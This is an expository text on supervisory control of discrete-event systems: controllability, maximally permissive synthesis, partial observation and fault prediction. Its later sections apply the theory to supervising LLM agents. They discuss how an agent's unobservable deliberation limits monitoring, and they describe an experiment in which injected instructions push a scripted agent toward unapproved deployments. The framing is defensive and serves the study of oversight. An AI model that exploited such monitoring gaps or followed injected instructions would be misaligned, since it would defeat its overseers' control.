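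In *A Formal Comparison of Controllability Definitions for Deterministic and Nondeterministic Automata*, Keiren and Reniers (2025) compare ten definitions of controllability, including the language condition and their own restatement of it in terms of states. The choice of definition matters little if the plant and the supervisor are both deterministic. Eight of the definitions then apply without further assumptions. Five of these, including the language condition, are equivalent, and the other three are stricter, so a supervisor that passes any of the eight also passes the language condition.

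With nondeterminism, some definitions of controllability accept supervisors that could not exist. Suppose an agent's *deploy* command either works, in which case a success message may follow, or corrupts a database, in which case an alarm may follow. The command is controllable, but the message and the alarm are not. One definition, nondeterministic partial bisimilarity, accepts a supervisor automaton that contains only the good outcome, because it requires the supervisor to match every outcome of an uncontrollable event but not every outcome of a controllable one. In reality, a supervisor that allows the command cannot choose its outcome. The language condition rejects this supervisor, because the plant can continue with *alarm* after *deploy* and the supervisor has no string in which it does. Keiren and Reniers give an abstract example of this kind. They also show that another definition,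 state controllability, lets a supervisor leave out one outcome of an uncontrollable event as long as it keeps another.

The language condition can be too weak. Suppose the supervisor automaton also has two branches after *deploy*, and only one of them permits the alarm. Its language contains *deploy* followed by the alarm, so it satisfies the condition. But the deployment may corrupt the database while the supervisor is in the branch without the alarm, and the supervisor would then have to block the alarm, which it cannot do. Two stricter definitions, one by Flordal and Malik and one by Kushi and Takai, rule this out. They require that, in every reachable joint state of the plant and the supervisor, the supervisor permits each uncontrollable event that the plant can produce. Keiren and Reniers prove that the two definitions are equivalent. When both automata may be nondeterministic, they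 are also the only existing alternatives that imply the language condition.

Keiren and Reniers argue that in practice an engineer should compare the plant with the closed loop, not with the supervisor automaton alone. Both comparisons give the same answer for the language condition, but they may not for the stricter definitions. A third definition, by Zhou and colleagues, becomes equivalent to those stricter definitions when applied to the closed loop. In one of Keiren and Reniers's examples, the supervisor passes but the closed loop fails, even though the supervisor disables nothing and the closed loop is identical to the plant. It fails because an uncontrollable event can follow one outcome of a command but not the other, while the strict definitions require the event to be possible after both. Failing the strict test therefore doesn't always mean that a supervisor tries to disable an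 uncontrollable event.

If a designer uses nondeterminism only as shorthand for a larger deterministic automaton, the language condition is sufficient, since it depends only on which strings the automata generate. If the outcomes really differ, the designer can often give each one its own uncontrollable event. *Deploy* then leads to a single intermediate state, followed by either *deployment succeeded* or *database corrupted*. This makes the automaton deterministic, but the supervisor can track its state only if it can observe which event occurred.

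## Computing the largest safe set of states

When a rule fails the controllability test, a supervisor can usually still enforce a stricter rule. For example, the rule that the printer may break down only once fails the test, but Cai gives two stricter rules that pass it. One requires the owner to sell the printer after its first breakdown, and the other requires the owner to repair it and never start it again. A rule that allows either course is also controllable, and its supervisor disables only the start event after a repair.

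### The best enforceable part of a rule

The union of controllable specifications is always controllable. Suppose K₁ and K₂ are controllable, and let s be a prefix of a string in their union. Then s is a prefix of a string in K₁ or K₂, say K₁. If the plant can produce an uncontrollable event σ after s, then sσ is also a prefix of a string in K₁, because K₁ is controllable. That string is also in the union, so the union is controllable.

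The same argument works for any number of specifications, even infinitely many. The union of all the controllable specifications inside a specification K is therefore controllable, and it is the largest of them. Ramadge and Wonham call it the supremal controllable sublanguage of K and write it K↑. If K satisfies the condition K̄ ∩ Lₘ = K from the theorem on marked behaviour, so does K↑, and therefore some nonblocking supervisor achieves exactly K↑ whenever K↑ is not empty.

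K↑ may be empty, but it always exists because the empty specification counts as controllable. For example, if the three-state machine started in its working state, a rule against breakdowns would have an empty K↑, because the first event could be a breakdown, which no supervisor could prevent.

In the basic theory, a best solution of this kind always exists. Ramadge and Wonham point out that it may not exist in extensions with communication delays or simultaneous events. It also may not exist when the supervisor cannot see every event. The designer may then have to choose among several solutions, each of which allows something that the others forbid.

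### The deletion algorithm

For a finite model, a program can compute the best solution by deleting states. If the rule concerns history, the program first turns it into a rule about the states of a product, as in the queue example. It then works on the reachable states:

1. Delete every forbidden state.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state, and repeat until there are no more.
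3. Delete every state from which no path through the remaining states leads to a marked state.
4. If step 3 deleted anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

If the initial state has been deleted, no supervisor can meet the requirements. If it remains, the supervisor disables a controllable event exactly when it would lead to a deleted state. For the printer that may break down only once, the program deletes the state in which the repaired printer is working again, so the supervisor disables the start event that leads there.

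The first two steps alone give the largest safe set, which is the largest set of non-forbidden states from which no uncontrollable event leads outside the set. A program can find it with a single backward search from the forbidden states along uncontrollable transitions. The search takes time proportional to the number of transitions.

The nonblocking requirement makes the computation longer, because deleting a dead end can make another state unsafe to keep. Cai shows this with a version of the warehouse in which one stretch of free space has two parts. The robot passes a traffic light to enter the first part. From there it can drive to the first shelf area or into the second part, with no light on either route. From the second part it can only continue past a light into the second shelf area, and there is no light between that area and the human station.

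The program deletes the human station and then the second shelf area. The second part of the free space is now a dead end, so step 3 deletes it. But the robot can drive there from the first part without passing a light, so when the program returns to step 2, it deletes the first part too. The supervisor must therefore stop the robot at the first light, before it leaves its station. If the program had stopped after one round, the robot could have gotten stuck in the dead end.

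The program always finishes, since every round except the last deletes at least one state and there are only finitely many.

### Why no other supervisor can allow more

Gu and Zhu prove that the resulting supervisor is maximally permissive. Their proof compares it with an arbitrary supervisor that is also safe and nonblocking. Let Y be the set of states that the closed loop can reach under this other supervisor. Suppose the algorithm deletes some member of Y, and consider the first time this happens. None of the three kinds of deletion could be responsible:

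- Step 1 deletes only forbidden states, and Y contains none because the other supervisor is safe.
- Step 2 deletes a state only if an uncontrollable event leads from it to a deleted state. The other supervisor cannot disable that event, so the deleted state would also belong to Y, and the algorithm would have deleted a member of Y earlier.
- Step 3 deletes a state only if it has no remaining path to a marked state. The other supervisor is nonblocking, so every member of Y has such a path within Y, and all of Y is still there.

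The algorithm therefore keeps all of Y. Every event that the other supervisor allows leads to a state in Y, so the computed supervisor allows it too. Gu and Zhu state the result for supervisors that use only the current state, but the same argument applies to those that use the full history. The argument also shows that the order of deletions does not affect the outcome.

The computed supervisor allows everything that any supervisor enforcing the same rule could allow. If it forbids something useful, the designer has to relax the rule or change the plant, for example by making another event controllable. Ramadge and Wonham use the same property to solve a problem with two limits, in which the closed loop must stay within an outer specification and include everything in an inner one. Such a supervisor exists exactly when the largest controllable part of the outer specification contains the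 inner one. The designer can use the inner specification to rule out supervisors that are safe only because they allow almost nothing.

Maximal permissiveness describes which events may happen. It does not account for how often a supervisor refuses a request, and that frequency matters if an agent can try again after each refusal.

### A cat and a mouse in a maze

Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, numbered 0 to 4. They suggest that the animals could stand for automated vehicles in a factory. Each door is for one animal only, and all but one are one-way:

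- **Cat:** 0→1, 1→2, 2→0, 0→3, 3→4, 4→0, and a two-way door between 1 and 3.
- **Mouse:** 0→2, 2→1, 1→0, 0→4, 4→3, 3→0.

The supervisor can close every door except the cat's two-way door. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. They must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The starting state is therefore the only marked state.

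The pair (2, 4) denotes the state with the cat in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. There are 25 states. Step 1 deletes the five in which both animals are in the same room. Step 2 deletes two more, (1, 3) and (3, 1), because the cat could walk through the open door and meet the mouse. No uncontrollable event leads from the remaining states to a deleted one, so the largest safe set has 18 states.

Suppose first that the designer cares only about safety. The supervisor then allows every move that stays within these 18 states. From the start, the cat can go to room 0, giving (0, 4), or the mouse can go to room 3, giving (2, 3). From (0, 4), the cat can go to room 1 or 3, giving (1, 4) or (3, 4), or the mouse can go to room 3, giving (0, 3). From (2, 3), the mouse can go to room 0, giving (2, 0), or the cat can go to room 0, which also gives (0, 3). No other state is reachable, so the closed loop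 has seven states, including the initial one.

The state (0, 3) is a deadlock. If the mouse moves, it enters the cat's room. If the cat goes to room 3, it meets the mouse, and if it goes to room 1, it may meet the mouse through the open door. The supervisor must therefore keep every door that either animal could use closed, which keeps the animals apart but prevents them from ever returning to their home rooms.

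To satisfy the second requirement, step 3 searches backwards from (2, 4) through the 18 states. The last move home can start from (1, 4) or (2, 0). One move earlier, the animals can be in (0, 4), (3, 4), (1, 0), (2, 1) or (2, 3), and one move before that in (3, 0). The search finds no others, so the algorithm keeps nine states, including (2, 4), and removes the other nine. The open door never leads out of the remaining nine, since it only connects (1, 4) with (3, 4) and (1, 0) with (3, 0), so the algorithm stops.

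This table shows what happens to each joint state:

| | Mouse in 0 | Mouse in 1 | Mouse in 2 | Mouse in 3 | Mouse in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat in 0** | forbidden | no way home | no way home | no way home | reached |
| **Cat in 1** | kept, not reached | forbidden | no way home | open door | reached |
| **Cat in 2** | reached | kept, not reached | forbidden | reached | start |
| **Cat in 3** | kept, not reached | open door | no way home | forbidden | reached |
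| **Cat in 4** | no way home | no way home | no way home | no way home | forbidden |

The closed loop reaches six of the nine states. Only one animal can be out at a time. While the cat is out, it can visit rooms 0, 1 and 3, and the mouse must stay in room 4. While the mouse is out, it can visit rooms 3 and 0, and the cat must stay in room 2.

Ramadge and Wonham reduce this supervisor to an automaton with two states, which record only whether both animals are at home. If they are, the cat's door from 2 to 0 and the mouse's door from 4 to 3 are open. When either animal leaves, both doors close until it returns. The cat's door from 3 to 4 and the mouse's door from 0 to 2 always stay closed, and all the others can stay open. Finding the smallest automaton for a given supervisor is NP-complete in general, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. But a designer may prefer a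 clearly structured automaton to the smallest one.

This result is strict almost entirely because the supervisor cannot close the open door. If it could, step 2 would delete nothing. All 20 non-forbidden states would have a path back to the initial state, and the closed loop would reach all of them except (2, 1) and (4, 3). That makes 18 states, three times as many as it reaches with the door open. The cat could then visit room 4 and the mouse rooms 1 and 2, which no correct supervisor can allow while the door stays open.

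### How the cost grows

If the plant has m states and the rule's automaton has n, the algorithm needs at most about mn rounds. Each round takes time proportional to the size of the product if the set of events is fixed, so Ramadge and Wonham give a bound of order m²n². The computation happens before the system runs. Gu and Zhu note that at run time, the supervisor only looks up which events it allows in the current state.

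This computation is difficult when m is large. Each additional animal in the maze would multiply the number of joint states by five. Expanding one of Gu and Zhu's Petri nets, whose marks carry data, into an ordinary net can make it exponentially larger, and the set of reachable states can be exponentially larger than the expanded net.

In general, no method is likely to avoid this growth. Gohari and Wonham (2000), in *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework*, concluded that a polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely to exist for either plants with many components or rules made up of many separate requirements. According to *PSPACE-completeness of modular supervisory control problems* (2005), deciding whether a supervisor can make a system of many components meet an overall specification is PSPACE-complete. The problem is therefore among the hardest that can be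 solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and experts believe that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

Even checking the nonblocking property is hard for a system given as a list of components, although it takes linear time for a single deterministic automaton (Masopust, 2017, *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*). No polynomial-time method is known for checking whether many automata, each nonblocking on its own, are nonblocking together. The problem is NP-complete even if the automata share only one event.

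These results concern the worst case. Real systems usually have structure that a program can exploit, and most practical methods do so by splitting the problem into parts or representing sets of states more compactly.

### Several supervisors instead of one

Modular synthesis computes a separate supervisor for each rule. All the supervisors monitor the same plant, and an event can happen only if every one of them allows it. Each supervisor can be small and easy to understand.

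Ramadge and Wonham give the example of a factory in which two machines put parts into a buffer and a third takes them out. The buffer must not overflow, the third machine must not take a part from an empty buffer, and repairs must follow a certain order. For a buffer with three slots, a single supervisor that enforces all these rules has 96 states and 302 transitions. Several small supervisors together produce the same behaviour.

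One of these supervisors prevents overflow by subtracting the number of feeding machines that are working from the number of empty slots. When the result is zero, it disables the start events of both feeding machines. It has to reserve a slot before a machine starts because it cannot stop the machine from finishing and delivering its part. Another supervisor counts the full slots and disables the third machine's start event when no slots are full.

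But separate supervisors may block the system when combined, as they did with Lima's two philosophers. Suppose each room in the maze has its own supervisor, which only has to keep the two animals from being in that room together. The supervisor for room 0 forbids only (0, 0). The supervisor for room 3 forbids (3, 3) and must also avoid (1, 3) because of the open door. Under either of these supervisors alone, the animals can always get home.

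When both supervisors are active, the animals may still reach (0, 3). There, the supervisor for room 0 keeps the mouse from entering the cat's room, and the supervisor for room 3 keeps the cat from going to room 1 or room 3. Together they stop both animals, although either supervisor alone could leave one free to move. With all five room supervisors, the closed loop is the seven-state one with the deadlock.

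Ramadge and Wonham call two rules nonconflicting if every prefix they share can be extended to a complete string they share. If the largest controllable parts of the separate rules are nonconflicting, their intersection is the largest controllable part of the combined rule, so a designer can compute them separately. Prefix-closed rules always meet this condition because every prefix counts as complete. The room rules conflict once the designer also requires that both animals can return home.

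When supervisors conflict, the designer can add another one to coordinate them, as Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues (2020) explain in *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*. In the maze, the coordinator has to prevent the cat from leaving room 2 while the mouse is in room 3, and the mouse from leaving room 4 while the cat is in room 0. This removes the deadlock and gives the same six states as before. But checking for conflicts can take a lot of computation. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) notes that this check is also PSPACE-complete.

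Goorden and colleagues look for models that do not need synthesis. In some models of large infrastructure, each rule allows a motor or other actuator to act only if certain other components are in suitable states. They found that synthesis often added no restrictions to such rules, because the rules already formed a nonblocking and maximally permissive supervisor.

A graph of which components depend on which others through the rules is enough to recognise these cases without listing the states. If the model has the right form and the graph has no cycles, synthesis is unnecessary. If there are cycles, the program needs to consider only the components and rules involved in them. Cycles matter because components in them can end up waiting for each other. In the maze, for example, whether the cat may move depends on where the mouse is, and vice versa.

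Another approach arranges the supervisors in a tree. It assigns each rule to a small group of components that includes every component the rule mentions, then computes a supervisor for each group. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (Baubekova, Goorden and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a training model of a production line with six stations, 28 actuators and 59 sensors. A single supervisor would have had 2.2 × 10²⁵ states. An earlier grouping needed 24 supervisors with 50,638 states in total. The paper's new method, which treats components that interact with many others separately within each group, needs 50 supervisors but only 7,393 states in total.

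A poor grouping can make the supervisors larger. For part of a smaller production system, the separate supervisors had 18,118 states in total under one grouping and 125,880 under another, which singled out one arm of a robot as a component shared by the whole system. When Baubekova and colleagues also singled out the robot itself within its group, the total fell to 5,089. Unless the rules are prefix-closed, the designer must still check that the supervisors do not block one another.

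### Representing sets of states as diagrams

Symbolic methods treat the problem as a whole without listing its states one by one. Most represent a set of states as a binary decision diagram, a graph used to check whether a given state is in the set. At each node, the program checks one bit of the state's binary code and follows one of two branches, until it reaches "yes" or "no". Identical parts of the graph are merged, so a huge set with a regular pattern may need only a small diagram.

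The deletion algorithm can then work on whole sets of states instead of checking them one by one. It combines the diagram for the deleted states with one for the uncontrollable transitions, and the resulting diagram represents all the states that step 2 must delete next.

The size of the diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it checks the bits. Suppose the maze has 1,024 rooms, so each animal's position takes ten bits. The forbidden states are those in which the two positions are the same. If the diagram checks the first bit of both positions, then the second bit of both, and so on, it needs 30 nodes for the checks. If it checks all ten bits of the cat's position first, it needs over a thousand, because it must have a separate node for each room the cat could be in before it checks the mouse's position.

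*Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how much the order matters for synthesised robot supervisors. The experiment used 17 versions of a task called Coffee and 42 orderings, with and without automatic reordering during the computation. All 7,140 runs produced a supervisor. The initial order mattered mainly for the versions with extended robot capabilities, especially those that used a separate bit for each possible value. Automatic reordering gave nearly all the benefit of the best fixed order.

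Other programs combine the components gradually and simplify the result after each step. In *Supremica*, Malik, Åkesson and colleagues use an ordinary desktop computer to compare several methods on models of manufacturing systems, car electronics and other applications. The largest model has 184 automata and 2.87 × 10¹⁷ reachable states. Gradual combination produced a supervisor for this model in about 11 seconds, but took about 17 minutes for a model with only 77 million states.

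The best method also depends on the model and the task. To check controllability in one model, Malik and colleagues needed seven seconds with decision diagrams, while a modular method had not finished after 20 minutes. For the largest model, the modular method took a tenth of a second, but decision diagrams took more than seven minutes.

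## Supervisors that cannot see every event

The supervisors described so far observe every event in the plant. Real supervisors depend on sensors, logs and messages, and some events do not appear in any of these. If two situations differ only in such events, the supervisor must make the same decision in both, even if they require different decisions.

### What the supervisor observes

An event is observable if the supervisor can detect it, and unobservable otherwise. Whether an event is observable is independent of whether it is controllable. For example, if a traffic light has no detector behind it, the supervisor can stop a vehicle there but can't tell whether the vehicle has gone once the light is green.

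The projection P erases the unobservable events from a string and keeps the others in order. P leaves the empty string empty, and for any string s and event σ,

P(sσ) = P(s)σ if σ is observable, and P(sσ) = P(s) if it is not

Two strings look the same to the supervisor if they have the same projection. Ramadge and Wonham also allow projections that give several events the same signal, which would suit a sensor that detects that a machine has broken down but not which one.

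A supervisor with partial observation bases its decision on P(s) instead of s, so it must allow the same events after any two strings s and t with P(s) = P(t).

### A file that changes after its check

Suppose an agent prepares a file for publication. The file starts unchecked. *Check* makes it checked, *edit* makes it unchecked again, and both can happen any number of times until *release* publishes the file. Releasing a checked file leads to the only marked state, and releasing an unchecked one leads to a forbidden state. The supervisor can disable *check* and *release* but not *edit*.

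If the supervisor can see edits, it disables *release* whenever the file is unchecked. The agent can edit and recheck the file any number of times, and can release it whenever the latest version has passed the check.

Suppose the agent edits the file through a program that the supervisor does not monitor. The supervisor then cannot distinguish the strings *check* and *check–edit*. Releasing the file is forbidden only after the second, but a safe supervisor must disable *release* after both. Another check doesn't help, because another unseen edit may follow it. The agent can therefore never release the file, and no supervisor is both safe and nonblocking, even though the plant, the rule and the controllable events have not changed.

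### When a specification is observable

Observability is the condition that fails here. According to *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, Lin and Wonham introduced it. A specification K is observable if, for all strings s and s′ in K̄ that look alike and every controllable event σ,

if sσ ∈ K̄ and s′σ ∈ L, then s′σ ∈ K̄

In other words, two histories that look the same to the supervisor must never require opposite decisions about the same event. According to Yin (2019), in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, observability essentially requires the supervisor to distinguish two states only if they need different control actions. The supervisor therefore does not have to know the plant's exact state.

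A supervisor with partial observation can achieve a nonempty prefix-closed behaviour K exactly when K is controllable and observable. This adds observability to the controllability condition in Ramadge and Wonham's theorem. Neither condition implies the other.

The proof adds one step to each half of the earlier one. If a supervisor that achieves K allows σ after s, it must also allow σ after any s′ in K that has the same projection as s, so s′σ is in K whenever the plant can produce s′σ. Conversely, if K meets both conditions, the supervisor can allow a controllable σ after an observation w whenever some s in K has projection w and sσ is in K. If the true history is a different string s′ with the same projection, observability ensures that s′σ is in K.

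A program can check observability in polynomial time. It builds an automaton called the twin plant, in which each state is a pair of plant states reached by two strings that look the same to the supervisor. It then searches for a pair whose two states require different decisions. If the rule depends on history, the program must first split states, as in the queue example.

### Acting on a state estimate

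While the system runs, the supervisor can keep a state estimate, which is the set of all states the plant might be in given the observations so far. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems*, describe the cycle:

1. Choose which events to allow.
2. Add every state that the plant could reach through allowed unobservable events.
3. Wait for an observable event σ, then replace each state in the estimate with the state that σ leads to, dropping those in which σ is impossible.

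To stay safe, the supervisor can disable a controllable event if it would leave the largest safe set from any state in the estimate.

In the file example, suppose the designer adds an observable *lock* event that prevents all further edits. The table shows the estimates after some short observations:

| Events seen | Possible states of the file | Is release safe? |
|---|---|---|
| none | unchecked | no |
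| check | checked, or unchecked | no |
| check, lock | locked and checked, or locked and unchecked | no |
| lock, check | locked and checked | yes |

The supervisor still can't see edits, but the agent can now release a file if it locks the file before checking it. If the agent checked first, an unseen edit could come between the check and the lock. A supervisor that sees edits would not need the lock.

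An estimate is a set of states, so a plant with m states can have up to 2ᵐ − 1 estimates. For 30 states that is over a billion, compared with at most 900 pairs in the twin plant. The observer, which is the automaton that contains all the reachable estimates, can therefore be exponentially larger than the plant. Yin points out that updating an estimate once takes only polynomial time, so a supervisor can track its current estimate without building the whole observer.

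This is enough for the safety rule above, but not for nonblocking. The designer generally has to look ahead through the possible estimates to check whether a decision will leave the agent stuck later. Cui and colleagues note that computing a supervisor under partial observation is PSPACE-hard. With full observation, the same task takes polynomial time in the number of plant states.

### Why there may be no best supervisor

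Suppose the supervisor can prevent edits by write-protecting the file, but still can't see them. There is no lock event. Compare two supervisors:

- **Early release:** It disables *edit* after the first check and allows *release*.
- **Late release:** It allows *edit* but not *release* after the first check. After the second check, it disables *edit* and allows *release*.

Both supervisors are safe and nonblocking. Only the first allows *check–release*, and only the second allows *check–edit*. A supervisor that allowed both strings would have to permit *release* after *check* but prevent it after *check–edit*, and it cannot distinguish *check* from *check–edit*. No correct supervisor can therefore allow everything that either of these allows, so the designer has to choose between them.

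The union argument for controllability fails for observability because observability is a condition on pairs of strings. One string may come from the first specification and a string that looks the same to the supervisor from the second, and neither specification's own test covers that pair. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, call observability "myopic" for this reason. Supervisors that force events under partial observation have the same problem.

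Normality is a stronger condition that avoids it. A prefix-closed specification K is normal if

K = L ∩ P⁻¹(P(K))

Here P⁻¹(P(K)) is the set of all strings that look to the supervisor like a member of K. A normal specification therefore includes every string that the plant can produce and that looks like an allowed one. Unions of normal specifications are normal, so every specification has a largest controllable and normal part, which a designer can use when no best solution exists.

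However, a supervisor for a normal specification can never disable an unobservable event. If s is allowed and the plant can follow it with an unobservable event, the longer string looks the same as s to the supervisor and must also be allowed. This rules out both supervisors for the file, since each disables unobservable edits. The largest normal solution lets the agent edit and check forever but never release.

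Ramadge and Wonham give an example in which normality costs less. Two vehicles travel from station A to station B along a one-way track with four sections, and they must never be in the same section. Lights control the entrances to sections 1, 2 and 4. Nothing can stop a vehicle from going on from section 2 to section 3, and the supervisor can't see a vehicle enter section 2. The table compares three solutions:

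| Supervisor | The second vehicle may leave A once the first enters | Joint states |
|---|---|---|
| Sees every event | section 2 | 30 |
| Cannot see entries to section 2, but can prevent them | section 3 | 28 |
| Cannot see entries to section 2 and does not prevent them (normal) | section 4 | 26 |

Ramadge and Wonham compute the normal solution, which never uses the light at section 2. Once the second vehicle leaves A, it may run on to the end of section 3, so it must wait at A until the first is in section 4. The middle solution uses the light to hold the second vehicle in section 1 until the first reaches section 4, so the second can leave A earlier.

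Cai and colleagues propose relative observability, a condition between the two. The designer first fixes a larger set of strings, then tests every candidate specification against all the look-alikes in that set. Because the set is the same for every candidate, any union of specifications that meet the condition also meets it, so a largest solution exists. The supervisor may disable unobservable events, so the method can find the 28-state solution for the vehicles. *Characterizations and Effective Computation of Supremal Relatively Observable Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2016) proves that a program can compute the largest solution in finitely many steps if finite automata describe the languages.

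The result depends on the fixed set. Cai and colleagues suggest using everything that the best supervisor with full observation would allow. In the file example, this set contains *check–edit*, so the agent still can't release anything. If the designer first removes from the set every sequence in which an edit follows a check, the early-release supervisor passes, but the designer has then chosen between the two supervisors by hand.

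### Predicting a bad state

Some faults are impossible to prevent, but a warning can still give people time to prepare. Researchers call a fault predictable, or prognosable, if the observations always show that it is coming, without false alarms.

Yin's definition uses two kinds of fault-free states. In a boundary state, the fault could be the next event. In an indicator state, the fault is certain to occur within some finite number of events. A system is predictable if every path to a boundary state reaches a point where the estimate contains only indicator states. An alarm is therefore justified only when the fault is certain to occur, whereas the deletion algorithm acts even when the fault is only possible.

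In *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems*, Hu, Miao and colleagues (2025) study how early a fault can be predicted. A system is k-prognosable if every fault is predictable k observable events in advance. In their example, a fault follows either a, b, b or c, b, b. A third path begins with an unobservable event, continues with a, a, b and then repeats c forever without a fault. After the first a, the system may be on either the faulty path or the harmless one. If the next event is b, the fault is certain, but only one more b occurs before it. The system is therefore 1-prognosable but not 2-prognosable, even though the fault on the path starting with c can be predicted as soon as c occurs.

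Hu and colleagues prove that a system is k-prognosable exactly when a particular set of strings is prefix-closed and normal. The set contains every fault-free string except those that lead towards a fault and look as if the fault is at most k observable events away. For k = 2 in the example, the string a is removed but the unseen event followed by a remains. The two strings look alike, so the set is not normal. The equivalence lets a designer use the methods for normality to compute a supervisor that makes faults predictable.

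Cui and colleagues require that every fault be predictable K steps ahead and that a fault follow every alarm within M steps, where M is at least K. For each possible history, they record whether it is certain, possible or impossible that the plant will be in a fault state after a given number of steps. The system meets the requirement if, after every observation, either none of the histories that fit it allows a fault at step K, or all of them make a fault certain by step M.

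Enforcing this is circular, because what will happen depends on decisions the supervisor has not yet made. The algorithm by Cui and colleagues attaches a guess about the future to each state in the estimate, then discards guesses that are inconsistent with later steps. It finds a supervisor whenever one exists, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the plant and the length of the forecast. No other correct supervisor allows everything this one does and more, but there may be several such supervisors, each allowing different behavior.

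Delays make prediction harder because a warning sign may arrive after the fault has occurred. Wang, Baldi and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations*, study a heating unit in which a dust reading precedes an unseen fan failure, which then causes a high temperature reading. If reports can lag by up to three events, a central monitor may still have only the dust reading three events after the failure, so it can't tell whether the fan has failed. With a lag of at most two events, the temperature reading has arrived by then and confirms the failure.

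### When an agent's deliberation is unobservable

An agent's internal deliberation can be modelled as a series of unobservable and uncontrollable events. Suppose an agent can settle on either a harmless plan or a harmful one, and both begin with the same tool calls. A rule that allows the next call under the harmless plan but forbids it under the harmful one is not observable, so the supervisor must either allow the call under both plans or refuse it under both.

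Prediction does not solve this problem. While the agent could still choose the harmless plan, the harmful outcome is not certain, so the plant is not in an indicator state. Once the agent has privately chosen the harmful plan, the outcome may be certain, but the supervisor's estimate still includes the harmless plan. The supervisor cannot raise an alarm that is sure to be right in either case. A written record of the agent's reasoning would help only if it reliably showed which plan the agent had chosen.

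Many useful rules don't depend on the plan. If a rule refers only to observable events and disables only observable events, it is normal, and the agent's unseen steps don't affect whether a supervisor can enforce it. Gu and Zhu's rule against deploying without approval qualifies if the supervisor sees every approval and every deployment. This no longer works in the file example, because the unseen step changes the file and so the same visible call has a different effect. The designer then has to make the step visible, prevent it, or refuse every call that the step could have made dangerous.

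## Deciding which events can be stopped

Whether a supervisor can observe an event depends on its sensors and logs, and whether it can disable the event depends on the equipment that carries it out. A program that computes a supervisor can't check either. It takes the designer's list of controllable events as given, so if the list includes an event that nothing can stop, the program may compute a supervisor that relies on stopping it. The proof of safety then holds for the model but not for the real system.

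Engineers who build supervisors for physical machines conventionally treat signals to actuators as controllable and signals from sensors as uncontrollable (Hendriks, Reniers and colleagues, 2025, *Overview and Performance Evaluation of Supervisory Controller Synthesis with Eclipse ESCET v4.0*). For example, a supervisor can withhold the command to lower a bridge, but it can't keep a sensor from reporting that a ship has arrived. This distinction is harder to make in software, because one component's output is another's input, and a single command can start a process that continues without further permission.

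Listing an uncontrollable event as controllable is much worse than the reverse, because the supervisor may then rely on disabling an event it cannot stop. If the designer lists a controllable event as uncontrollable, the computed supervisor never disables it. That supervisor may be stricter than necessary, but it is still safe and nonblocking, because a supervisor does not have to disable a controllable event. A designer who is unsure should therefore treat an event as uncontrollable. Gu and Zhu point out that enlarging the set of uncontrollable events can remove safe supervisors but never adds any. This caution may therefore leave no useful supervisor.

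### Four checks on a tool call

Gu and Zhu treat every proposal from the language model in their release agent as untrusted, and a trusted component checks each one before any tool carries it out. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao and Nuzzo (2026) also supervise agents at their tool calls, but they use temporal logic rules about the sequence of calls.

A proposal leads to an action only if it passes four checks:

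1. An interface must be able to translate the text into a controllable event that belongs to this agent. If the model writes that the human reviewer has approved the patch, the text matches no such event, because approvals belong to the reviewer.
2. A validator must accept the content of the call, for example by comparing it with a list of permitted values.
3. The event must be possible in the current state of the Petri net that models the workflow. Starting the rollout of a release, for instance, requires an unspent approval.
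4. The supervisor must allow the event, so the event must not lead to a state that the deletion algorithm has removed.

The trusted component does not apply these checks to tool results, incidents or the reviewer's decisions, because they have already happened by the time it detects them. It can only update its record of the current state. If it detects an event that the model rules out in that state, it stops accepting proposals and alerts a human, since the model may no longer describe the system.

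Gu and Zhu tested the checks with a script in place of a language model. The script normally proposed the correct next action, but 15% of the time it proposed a legitimate action two steps too early. An injected instruction also made it propose an immediate rollout, with a probability that Gu and Zhu varied from zero to one half. They ran the script 10,000 times for each value. Without any protection, about 15% of runs ended in an unapproved deployment even when there were no injections, because the script started the rollout too early. Classifiers that caught 70% or 90% of injected proposals did not prevent these cases, because the early proposals were not malicious. With the four checks, no runs ended in an unapproved deployment at any injection rate. The checks refused about 1.5 harmless proposals per run, but the script still completed every task.

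The zero follows directly from the third check, so the experiment illustrates the design more than it tests it. The script contains no incident, so the experiment also never exercises the supervisor. The supervisor matters when an injected instruction to publish arrives while releases are frozen. Publishing during a freeze is possible in the model because the publishing tool would carry out the command, so the proposal passes the third check and only the fourth stops it.

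### A release during a freeze

In Gu and Zhu's model, an incident can freeze all releases at any moment, and a later thaw event ends the freeze. A state is forbidden if a release has gone live during a freeze, even if the freeze has since ended. A rollout can start only when there is no freeze, but an incident may occur during the rollout. A run can end acceptably in three kinds of state, called marked states: the release is live, the patch has failed its checks or its review, or the agent has aborted a rollout that was caught in a freeze.

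The full model has 20 places and 18 transitions. The workflow has 16 possible stages, each with or without a freeze, so the model has 32 reachable states, two of them forbidden. Gu and Zhu compare this model with four simpler ones in which a rollout has only one phase, so the release goes live as soon as the rollout finishes.

In the first three designs, the supervisor can prevent a started rollout from finishing. Gu and Zhu call this assumption optimistic. In reality, the deployment infrastructure completes the rollout without further action by the agent, so the supervisor has no proposal to refuse. They call a model honest if it treats the completion of a rollout as uncontrollable, as the last two designs do.

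| Design | Reachable in the plant | Largest safe set | Left when nonblocking is also required | Reached in the closed loop | Can a release go live? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase, completion controllable, no abort or thaw | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | no |
| The same, with abort | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | no |
| The same, with abort and thaw | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | yes |
| The same, but completion uncontrollable | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | no |
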